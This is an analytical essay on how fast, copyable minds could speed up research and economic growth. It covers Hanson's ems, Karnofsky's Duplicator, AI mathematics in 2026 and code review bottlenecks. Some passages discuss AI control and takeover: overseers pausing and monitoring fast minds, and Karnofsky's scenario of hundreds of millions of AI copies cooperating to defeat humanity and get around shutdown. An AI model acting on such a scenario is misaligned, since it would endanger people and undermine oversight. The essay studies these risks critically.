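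### The film and its critics

The story became an animated film in 2024, which someone with the username Writer (2024) announced in a post that is also called *That Alien Message*. Arthur Frost adapted the text and Yudkowsky reviewed it. The plot is much the same, but the numbers have changed. In the film's script, a million years on Earth take the aliens barely three hours, and everything they have sent amounts to 167 minutes of video. That works out to 100 years per second, a speedup of about 3 billion, or a twentieth of the original. (Three more days then go by for the aliens, which the narrator describes as "lifetimes" on Earth. At this rate they would be 26 million years.)

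titotal turned up in the comments to call it a fun story and "a really bad analogy for AI risk", mainly because of what the humans have to work with. They have a universe to compute with, and can do physical experiments in it. An AI has whatever chips its owners provide, and until it has taken over some part of the world, the rest of humanity has more computing power than it does. To give it thousands of years of research is therefore misleading.

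The point about computing power seems correct. Even one very fast mind would need a great deal of it, and the story assumes a planet of them. The point about experiments is weaker, because for most of the plot the story's humans can't experiment on the aliens' world and can only watch and theorise. An AI could learn from books what the humans' own laboratories taught them about how physics can work.

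titotal also ridicules a passage in which the humans infer from the video that the aliens probably evolved asexually. Nobody could tell how a five-dimensional creature reproduces by watching it touch a rock, since far too many different biologies would fit. This is the objection to the apple again, and it succeeds again. But a real AI would not have to guess at our biology or our psychology, because we have written so much about both. In this respect it would be *better* placed than the humans in the story.

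The objection most relevant to oversight is that the aliens have never done this before, whereas AI developers have built a long series of weaker systems and run many at once. One is therefore more likely to misbehave visibly before any is strong enough to win. In titotal's more realistic version, the aliens begin by warning that the last civilisation they contacted got people killed, that they are monitoring this one's every move, and that they will delete it at the first sign of trouble.

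Overseers with that kind of experience could do a great deal that the story's aliens never try, such as recording everything the fast minds send out and pausing the simulation while they read it. This would cancel the speed advantage, but it would take many readers. A current model that writes 60 tokens a second produces about 5 million in a day. A person reads about 5 a second, so it would take 36 people, each reading for eight hours, to keep up with that one model. That is expensive but possible for a single system, but with thousands of copies the developers would have to let other AI systems do most of the reading, and would then need a reason to trust those systems.

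In reply to titotal, mako yass thought that a list of differences doesn't make an analogy bad, because people should reason from a model they have tested against many stories rather than assume that the story most like the present will happen again. Another reader found this too generous, since the story looks very much like what Yudkowsky actually expects, with an extremely fast takeoff and no warnings. Ryan Greenblatt agreed with titotal that the analogy is poor, but called the story a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for the narrower conclusion that AI systems would threaten humanity's existence if they were very superhuman and misaligned, meaning that they had goals their makers did not intend, and if nobody had taken serious countermeasures. I think the story can't support much more than that, and it leaves open how likely any of those conditions is.

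## A year of work in a day: the time chamber and the emulated brain

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by Gwern Branwen, imagines two people in a sealed room, whereas the fast humans in "That Alien Message" have a whole planet to think with. The room comes from *Dragon Ball Z*, a Japanese animated series in which fighters use it to train before a battle. Its door opens once a day, and the people inside live through a full year between openings, a speedup of 365. Branwen asks what anyone would do with such a room in the real world and finds surprisingly few uses for it.

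One reason is that the people inside still age. A student could go in and come out a few weeks later with a dozen doctorates, but she would be about 40 and would have spent her best years in something like a prison. She could have earned the same degrees outside in the same number of years of her life, and in better living conditions.

Nothing can enter or leave the room until the year is up. The food has to keep for twelve months, and anyone who falls seriously ill can be treated only by the other occupant, who may not be a doctor. The room has no sun or soil, so a greenhouse would need its own power supply, and tending it could take up most of the day. Running Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, was full-time work for many highly skilled people.

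A researcher also can't bring a whole laboratory and library with her. If her laptop fails or she runs out of a chemical, she may wait most of a year for the next delivery. A question that one email would settle can delay her project for just as long.

She also loses her critics. Branwen thinks research easily goes wrong when people don't explain their work to others and defend it. A lone researcher may build on mistakes that a colleague would have caught, follow a dead end for months, or reinvent something standard in another field. People seem to be worse at finding faults in their own ideas than in other people's, possibly because human reasoning evolved for winning arguments. Taking a group along helps, but its members can still persuade each other of something false, or lack the one expert they need. The scholars in Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem* shut themselves away for a thousand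 years at a time, and Branwen thinks a real group that did this would almost certainly waste the time.

The room does help people facing a deadline. An athlete injured just before the Olympics could recover overnight, and a hedge fund could give its analysts a year to study the market before it reopens, though such uses mostly change who wins. Pure mathematics also suits the room because it needs little besides books and paper, but Branwen doubted that mathematicians were often in enough of a hurry to justify the cost.

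The chamber would also suit anything that just needs time. Wine and cheese could mature in days, and an engineer could find out in about 27 years whether a clock built to last 10,000 years actually lasts that long. Scientists could study ageing in monkeys, if someone were willing to spend years locked in with them. Branwen concludes that a world with many such rooms would look much like ours, apart from sudden bursts of progress in a few fields.

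### Four differences, and a fifth

Branwen is mainly interested in an emulated brain running at 365 times human speed. Like the people in the room, it is cut off from the physical world and does a year of thinking each day. Branwen argues that even if the room is nearly useless, the emulation would not be, because the two differ in four ways.

The first is that an emulation can communicate. The delays are still unpleasant, since a web page that loads in one second takes over six minutes of the emulation's time, and a colleague's reply the next day takes a year. But the emulation can ask a question at any time and work on something else while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it can slow down to ordinary speed until the answer comes.

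Switching tasks helps with some kinds of delay much more than others. Suppose a project takes twenty rounds, each with a week of thinking and then a day of waiting for a colleague's reply. An ordinary researcher finishes in 160 days. The emulation does each week of thinking in 28 minutes but still waits a day for each reply, so it finishes in a little over 20 days, about eight times as fast. During each day's wait, it has time for a week's thinking on each of 52 other projects. Its total output can therefore rise by the full factor of 365, even though each project goes only about eight times as fast. This assumes that the colleagues can answer about 52 questions a day instead of one a week. If they can't, the questions pile up and the gain shrinks.

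Second, the emulation doesn't have to bring a year's supplies, because power stations and chip factories outside keep it running, though someone has to pay for the hardware. Third, its owner can alter it and give it new resources at any time, whereas a person in the room has only what she brought. Fourth, it doesn't age, so it can earn the dozen doctorates without growing older.

Branwen argues that people who dismiss speedups are picturing the time chamber when they should be picturing the emulated brain. The four differences between the two answer anyone who thinks a fast mind would be stuck in a box with nothing to work on, but it is unclear whether real sceptics think that. Branwen raises this as a question about critics who mock "brains in a box", without showing that any particular critic's argument depends on the chamber.

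The first four differences favour the emulation, but a fifth favours the room. The room speeds up everything inside it, including animals and cells, while a computer speeds up only the thinking. A biologist who takes a tray of cells into the room has a year's growth to study a day later, but an emulated biologist, even with the best laboratory in the world, has only one day's growth. So a sceptic who pictures the room overestimates what the emulation could do in experiments on living things.

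### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, an essay published on his website The Technium in late 2008, Wired magazine's founding executive editor Kevin Kelly based an argument on how slow experiments are. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that people or machines can solve a problem just by thinking about it smartly enough. He was answering a scenario in which a new AI works out how to design proteins within hours, emails its orders to laboratories, and has the parts for nanotechnology two days later. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

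Kelly argues that no mind could work out how cells age by reading all the published biology, because the data needed don't exist yet. Getting them requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run as fast as the computer allows, but someone has to check the simulation against real cells, which still grow at their usual speed.

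The AI in the scenario Kelly attacks is on the internet, sends orders to laboratories and doesn't grow old, yet he still expects it to wait for its results. He is clearly not picturing the room, so Branwen's thesis doesn't apply to him, and none of the four differences answers his objection.

A reply called *Think Twice* (2013) tries to answer it by arguing that people often have everything they need for a discovery but fail to make it for centuries. The Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but nobody is known to have flown in one until 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through one until 1665. A better thinker might find many such missed opportunities in what we already know. This is plausible, but the examples are all discoveries we now know were possible, so they don't show how many remain or whether a cure for ageing is among them.

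*Think Twice* also points out that a little data can be enough. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to describe, because they already knew his face. An AI that has read all of biology would have the same kind of advantage with new data.

Researchers can also run experiments in parallel, automate them and choose them better. *Think Twice* cites the Second World War as a sign of what is possible, since radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within six years, and guesses that innovation ran at three or four times its usual rate. Even if that guess is right, an enormous increase in money and effort sped up innovation by a factor of four at most, far short of 365. Researchers also still have to run experiments in sequence when one depends on the results of another, however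 well they choose them.

Kelly is right that a smarter mind would not bring instant cures, but it doesn't follow that readers can relax, as he tells them. He himself hopes that AI will significantly accelerate discovery. If fifty years of medical progress took ten, the world would change very quickly, even though little would happen on the first day. His examples also come from biology and physics, and an AI has plenty to do in fields that don't need cell experiments or particle colliders.

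### Proofs at machine speed

Mathematics is the obvious place to look for thinkism working, and there was an example in 2026. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI result on the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic maps can be reversed. Others had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI followed on 6 October with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 open problems that the model solved fully or partly, out of about 4,000 it attempted. The results took an average of about three hours of computing each. If the failed attempts took as long, the total was about 32 hours of computing per result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that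 most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10 per cent chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. Even well-informed people had badly underestimated what more thinking could achieve here.

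Kelly wrote that without experiments and prototypes, "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results." In mathematics a correct proof is itself a result, so the field is a poor test of Kelly's claims about cells. Williams also raises the possibility that the ability behind these proofs doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. Mathematics is a poor test of Branwen's thesis too, because pure mathematics was one of the few things the time chamber was good for.

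The proofs are more informative about isolation. Anthropic has described an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in which Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subordinate agents that refereed one another's work. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. They didn't prove it, but Claude raised the share of those zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The agents also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already proved the same result, which a researcher in the room can't do.

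Critics that run at the same speed can therefore do some of what colleagues do, without the year-long wait for a reply. But this was only one success, and agents that share a model may also share its blind spots. The work also involved people, as a staff member kept telling Claude to carry on and two of Anthropic's mathematicians checked the result.

Checking has also become much faster. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Within about a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

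Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis went online that day too. He had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had reported problems they had found with AI models' help (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The faster response was partly due to many more people being able to read the draft. Still, it shows how much a mathematician can lose by working with very few critics.

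Understanding the Lean proof will take far longer than checking it did. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas will take years. In an article by The Decoder, Tao warns of "proof overload", in which results arrive faster than mathematicians can review and absorb them.

### Code that waits for people

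Branwen imagined Google sending its Android programmers into the room and getting a year of new code back the next day. Somebody would then have to review the code, test it under real conditions and deliver it to customers. He offered this as a limit on what the room could achieve, but it applies equally to an emulation, which could send messages to people outside but couldn't make them review code any faster.

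Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured something close to this among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened next. The gains were enormous at the start of the process and small at the end:

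| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, but only the first figure includes the effect of autonomous agents, which work through a task on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate the agents' effect on releases because agents can't release software themselves. Without the agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30 per cent rise in releases, though the gap is still very large.

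To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of what the previous stage produced, *X*, and new human effort, *H*. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. In the standard formula, it gives an output *Y* of

Y = (aX⁻³ + (1 − a)H⁻³)^(−1/3)

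where *a* is the weight on *X*. Take equal weights as an illustration, and start with *X* and *H* both at 1, so that *Y* is 1 as well. Now let AI produce an unlimited amount of *X* while human effort stays the same. The first term vanishes, and *Y* rises only to the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Amdahl's law with the same weights would allow a doubling. An endless supply of code is of little use at a stage where the same few people have to review it.

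Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. The study also looked at four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps aren't much good or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

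AI tools have spread widely since then. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. It cautions that such figures don't show how much more usable software people produced.

Kelly's point about slow cells can't explain why software releases lag behind, because software development doesn't depend on cells. Releases are mostly held up by other people, who have to decide whether the code is safe to merge and whether the product is worth using. Mathematicians could hand over a large part of their checking to Lean because it has an exact standard for a valid proof, but no program has an exact standard for a good app. The contrast also depends on what counts as the final product of mathematics. If it is a theorem that people understand and can use, then the Riemann proof still needs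 human readers, much like unreviewed code.

Laws and institutions can also cause delays, but limits that come from people can loosen, unlike the limit set by a cell's growth rate. Demirer expects AI to take over some of the later stages of software work, at least where they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Companies that compete on speed also have a reason to replace the people their machines wait for, and high-frequency traders have already done so. Branwen notes that no human was in the loop when automated trading at Knight Capital was losing hundreds of millions of dollars.

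## Workers who can be copied: ems and the Duplicator

However fast a researcher thinks, she still has to wait for the people who check her work. A company that can copy her can get around this by copying her reviewers too. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a society of such workers in *The Age of Em* (2016). In the book, a firm scans the brain of one very able person, trains the resulting emulation, or em, for a job, and makes a million copies that all know how to do it.

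Hanson assumes that emulation is cheap and uses standard economics and other sciences to predict what would follow. In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he treats each em as a sealed box, so nobody can merge two ems or extract just the part that plays music. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, because economists are best at predicting such markets.

In Hanson's scenario, copies of about a thousand people earn most of the wages, and the typical em thinks a thousand times as fast as a human. Short-lived copies do most of the work. Each does one task and then ends or retires to a slow, cheap life. An em that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware time as one that also rests for sixteen. Hanson imagines a plumber who splits into a thousand copies every morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end.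 The survivor remembers an easy life of working two hours a day, although the copies together spend about 99 per cent of their time on plumbing.

A critique on Econlib (2016) objects to Hanson's frequent argument that ems would do what humans do in the same situation. Hanson also expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group, and they might well choose humble workaholics with almost no personal life. What most humans do would then be a poor guide to what ems do.

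### Why wages fall

If the first em lawyer earns $200,000 a year and her hardware rents for $10,000, whoever runs her can make another $190,000 by starting a second copy. Rivals do the same with their own lawyers, and every extra lawyer makes legal work cheaper. The copying continues until one more copy would barely cover her costs.

Hanson lists those costs in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* They are the rent and running costs of the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of copies, and the cost of getting a second productive em to compete for the job. The training cost almost disappears, because a $1 million education shared among a million copies comes to a dollar each. Once ems from about a thousand scanned people are competing, Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities.

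Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that when population can outgrow output, wages fall close to subsistence. Another post on Econlib calls his model a colossal failure for biological humans but says it works for minds that people can copy like software.

Machines have not done this to human wages so far. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson explains that machines lower wages by taking over some jobs and raise them by making the remaining human jobs more valuable. On balance, wages rise while machines do only a few jobs, but they can fall once machines do most of them. Hanson therefore expects that humans could no longer live on their wages, though anyone who owned shares or land could grow rich quickly.

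### The Duplicator

Hanson's ems are faster and more able than the average worker, and there are more of them, so it is hard to tell which of these changes matters. Holden Karnofsky isolates copying in *The Duplicator* (2021), using a machine borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. A person walks in and two identical adults walk out, with the same skills and memories. They think at ordinary speed, and each copy costs something to make.

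The Duplicator would let a biologist with more ideas than time have copies of herself test them all. But Karnofsky's main argument is about a loop that he thinks drove economic growth for most of history. More people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people, so growth sped up. Over the last few centuries, people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Extra output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. The Duplicator would let extra output produce more people again, and Karnofsky thinks the economy could then double every year or even every month.

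Karnofsky gives an example that starts with 100 people, who each produce one unit a year. Every 10 units pay for one more copy, and the first year's ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent. If the number of ideas keeps rising in proportion to the number of people, and each idea helps as much as the last, the equations reach infinity in about 14 years. He says atoms or energy would run out first.

Ideas may also get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that growth still accelerates if two numbers add up to more than one. The first measures how well research effort turns into productivity, and is about 0.32 according to a study of the US economy. The second is the exponent relating output to the stock of machines, including AI workers, when technology stays the same. It would be one if doubling the machines doubled output. With the US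 estimate for the first number, growth accelerates if the second exceeds about 0.68.

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky considers copies that run on computers. He expects an even larger effect, partly because their owners could speed them up. Hanson disagrees about speed, and his list of "growth myths" includes the idea that fast ems greatly increase growth. He assumes that running an em twice as fast costs twice as much, so one fast em does the work of two ordinary ones for the same money. On that assumption, speed mainly helps with serial work and coordination. Hanson imagines replacing a firm's top 21 managers with one who runs 21 times as fast, which would remove the need for meetings among them.

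### The growth loop

Copying can produce very fast growth even without new ideas. Let *L* be the number of copies and *A* the amount each produces in a year. Total output is

Y = A × L

Suppose people save a share *s* of output and spend it on new copies, which cost *c* each. They add *sY*/*c* copies a year, or (*sA*/*c*) × *L*. The workforce therefore grows at the rate

g = sA / c

and doubles every 0.69/*g* years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). If a copy produces $100,000 a year and costs $50,000, and people save half of all output, then

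g = (0.5 × 100,000) / 50,000 = 1 per year

The workforce and its output both double in 0.69 years, or a little over eight months. The doubling time is proportional to the cost of a copy:

| Cost of a copy | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.1 | about 7 years |
| $50,000 | 1 | about 8 months |
| $15,000 | 3.3 | about 2.5 months |
| $6,000 | 8.3 | about 1 month |

Monthly doubling therefore requires each copy to earn back its price in about three weeks. These figures also assume that copies last forever. If a fifth of them wore out each year, the eight-month doubling time would rise to about ten months.

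Hanson's point that wages fall to the cost of hardware is compatible with a worker producing $100,000 a year on $50,000 of hardware. Hardware that earns 200 per cent a year is expensive to rent, because its owner could use it to run a copy instead. The em can produce $100,000 and pay nearly all of it in rent, so the owners of the hardware get the gains.

Hanson gets his own estimate from the time that today's factories take to produce their own mass, and from history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated that humanity doubled about every 250,000 years as hunters and every 900 years as farmers, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. The two transitions sped up growth roughly 250 times and 60 times. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which is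 shorter than his own figures imply.)

Two earlier jumps are too few to show much of a trend. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also objects that Hanson gives no rule for when such a trend applies, and argues that people should reason from causes instead. Hanson replied that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating a rate. The growth loop does offer a basis, with the advantage that people can check *s*, *A* and *c* separately.

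### Land, machines and customers

The formula makes growth look easy because it treats output as proportional to the number of copies. In the formula, the millionth copy produces as much as the first and needs only its own hardware.

Suppose instead that copies also need land or some other input in fixed supply, and that output rises only with the 0.7th power of *L*. Ten times as many copies then produce five times as much, and the growth rate falls by half. With a thousand times as many copies, it falls to an eighth. The boom slows over time, though it could still be very large before it ends.

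Copies also need ordinary machines and buildings, which people can make more of at a price. Erdil and Besiroglu include these in a model based on the US economy. They find growth above 30 per cent a year if a worker costs less than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

If people save half of output, the limit is about $56,000. With copies at $50,000, just under that limit, output takes more than two years to double instead of eight months. That would still be far faster than any growth in history.

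Physical work could be a tighter limit. Karnofsky's duplicated people have bodies, but his digital people don't. He considers this a minor problem because robots could in principle do the mining and manufacturing needed to make more computers. But *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human workers stay necessary however much computing power there is. If the task can be automated but requires a very large amount of computing power, they stay necessary only while computing power is limited.

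Jones and Tonetti similarly find that automation produces explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in production, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of removing these links. In its model, production generates data, the data help to automate more tasks, and investment supplies the machines. Output becomes infinite in finite time even if production needs both machines and people at any given level of automation, because the share of work that needs people keeps shrinking. The two results conflict only if some task can never be automated, even with more data. That seems more likely for work that requires a licence or a human presence than for assembling servers.

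*The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) objects to Hanson that somebody has to buy what the copies produce, and people without wages can't buy much. Hanson answers that humans could live on investment income if they kept a constant share of the capital. This works for the economy as a whole, because owners who save half of output buy the new copies themselves. But it doesn't help people who own no capital, and an economy that mostly builds computers to run more workers might double every few months without making most people better off.

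### What a copy costs to run

The loop depends so heavily on *c* that it matters what an artificial worker costs in practice. On its 20 watts, the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, by common estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu use the higher figure, which comes to about 3 × 10²² operations a year. At 2023 prices, a dollar of AI hardware could do about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year, so

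(3 × 10²²) / (2 × 10¹⁸) = $15,000 per worker

That price is low enough for a doubling time of two and a half months in the simple loop, assuming the software uses its operations as well as a brain does.

Power is a bigger problem. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. This hardly matters for one worker running on one chip, since a year's electricity costs about $600 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. But a million such workers would need 0.7 gigawatts, and if their number doubled every month, after about a year they would need all the electricity the world now generates. Chips as efficient as the brain would delay that by only five months. If the number of workers doubled every eight months instead, those running on H100s would reach the same limit in about eight years. Monthly doubling can't last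 long unless power stations and chip factories multiply just as fast, and chip factories currently take years to build.

The first copy of a leading AI model is expensive to run because the model takes up many chips. Those chips can serve many users at once, because every copy uses the same weights (the numbers set by training), so further copies cost little until the chips are fully occupied. Ems would probably share hardware less easily, because each one's connections would change as it learned.

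Users usually pay for a model by the token, so the yearly cost of an AI worker depends on how much text it produces. Running continuously at 60 tokens a second, a typical speed for a leading model in 2026, it would write about 1.9 billion tokens a year. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost about $47,000, plus the cost of reading its instructions and files. A person who types one token a second for 2,000 hours a year produces 7.2 million tokens, which would cost $180 at the same price.

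The two figures differ by a factor of about 260, and both could describe "one worker". An hour of an em's time replaces an hour of a person's, but a model may use a few hundred tokens for a job or millions, depending on how long it reasons and how often it fails. To put a current model into the growth loop, one would need its cost per finished job, including the cost of checking the results, and not just its price per token.

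Anthropic's price for its faster mode roughly fits Hanson's assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed, although price is only a rough guide to the company's own costs.

### One group of copies or many firms?

In November 2008, Hanson argued with Yudkowsky and the researcher Carl Shulman about who would control the first ems. All three expected enormous changes, but they disagreed about whether ems would spread through ordinary competition or give one group a sudden, decisive lead.

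Hanson began with *Emulations Go Foom* ("foom" is slang for an AI that explodes in power). He expected a fierce race, but doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead, because news of a working em would attract huge investment and technical secrets would leak. Once an em cost less than a professional's salary, the revenue would tempt somebody to start selling, though customers and regulators might take months or years to accept the product. The winners might make trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson did not see how anyone could take over the world.

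Shulman thought this overlooked what the leading project could do with its own product. Until its first success, the project depends on a few thousand engineers of mixed ability. After that, it can copy the best of them by the million, and a government could give it much of the country's computing power to run the copies. Because the copies would start out with the same aims, they would also be far more cohesive than the staff of an ordinary company. The project would not need to sell anything until its lead was secure, and Shulman thought it absurd to expect governments to leave it in private hands.

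He put the argument into a formula. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge about making ems, measured in researcher-years, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

and *e* rises as *s* does, because researchers find ways to run ems more cheaply. A project that suddenly acquires more hardware gets a larger boost from every improvement.

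Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how *e* responds to *s*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time from a year to five weeks. If *e* rises only with the square root of *s*, each doubling takes longer than the last, however much hardware the project has, and adding hardware brings a burst of progress that fades. Neither Hanson nor Shulman had data on this. Hanson expected easy savings at first and hard ones later, which is closer to the second case, while Shulman thought that millions of brilliant copies would find enough improvements to keep going.

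*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Reducing the computing power each model needs acts like population growth, because the same computers can then run more AI researchers. Improving the models' abilities alone doesn't sustain an acceleration, since it only spreads the existing computing power over more kinds of work.

Hanson also replied that an em engineer is not really cheap for the company that made her, because it gives up what it could have earned by renting her out. Yudkowsky answered that the leader still gets its ems at wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail, and that this advantage grows over time. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. I think Hanson and Miller are right once there is a market for ems. But as long as the leader keeps its ems to itself,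 its rivals can't hire any, however much they borrow.

Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about how ems would take losing their jobs. Shulman imagined a server farm with millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. When a newer language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work more cheaply, and the Alices can no longer pay their rent. In the Age of Em they would face eviction, which for most of them means death. Shulman argued that Hanson's peaceful economy needs some powerful way to make them accept this, and that the same methods of control would let one group dominate everyone else.

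In a reply called *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, Hanson pointed out that many poor societies have accepted early death and extreme inequality without becoming totalitarian. He also suggested practical measures, such as promising obsolete ems a slow retirement in virtual reality, or training each group of copies in several skills so that they don't all become obsolete together. Shulman agreed that such measures might work, and took this as support for his own argument. Hanson thought it was a huge step from repossessing hardware and checking work histories to ruling the world, and neither convinced the other.

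A live debate in 2011 was also inconclusive. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, so both men lost votes.

So far, AI companies have mostly behaved as Hanson expected em makers to. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other and rent out copies of their models to almost anyone who pays. But the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 came from an internal model, which is the kind of private head start that worried Shulman. How much such a lead matters depends on how long a company can keep it and how much it speeds up the company's own research.

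### How far brain emulation has come

Hanson expected ems to arrive before AI could match people. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries, so *The Age of Em* assumes that AI will be less than halfway there when ems arrive. AI has since moved far ahead of brain emulation.

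*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have mapped all the connections in the brains of several adult fruit flies, and whole-brain models of the fly reproduce some known patterns of activity. In mice, researchers can record from about a million neurons of the cortex. But no method can yet record every electrical spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal at once, even a worm.

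The cost of mapping a brain's connections has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. A map also doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning, and nobody can yet reliably infer this from structure alone. Computers can run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons, so they don't model any particular person.

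Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

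## A population of human-level minds against humanity

Hanson's copied workers compete with one another for jobs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers such copies working together against everyone else. He thinks they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain the whole human race.

Bostrom and others had already argued that a superintelligent AI could defeat humanity with strategies and inventions that no human could devise. Karnofsky finds that plausible but thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. The AI systems he describes can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He argues that they would be dangerous because there would be many of them, with a shared aim.

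He asks readers to imagine that another planet has a fast-growing population of highly skilled people, about as large as ours, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those people even though none of them can set foot on Earth, and that we should therefore worry about an equally large population of AI systems without bodies.

Unlike the other planet in the story, AI systems run in data centres that people own, guard, supply with power and could switch off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects a large enough population of them to find some way around it, especially if the AI systems that people turned to for help were also working against humanity.

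### Counting the copies

Karnofsky gets his population from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Let *C* be the number of operations that go into training and *r* the number per second that one copy needs. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power used for training could instead run

N = C / (r × 3.15 × 10⁷)

copies for a year each. He adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. With 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ a second for running,

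N = 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸

That is about 300 million copies, or 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky calls this a starting point because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. Hanson's ems set off the same growth loop.

Karnofsky was imagining a model trained around 2036, and training runs are still much smaller than the one he assumed. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028. The computation needed to run a model is also uncertain. Karnofsky used a tenth of the report's central estimate, while the last column below uses the full central estimate.

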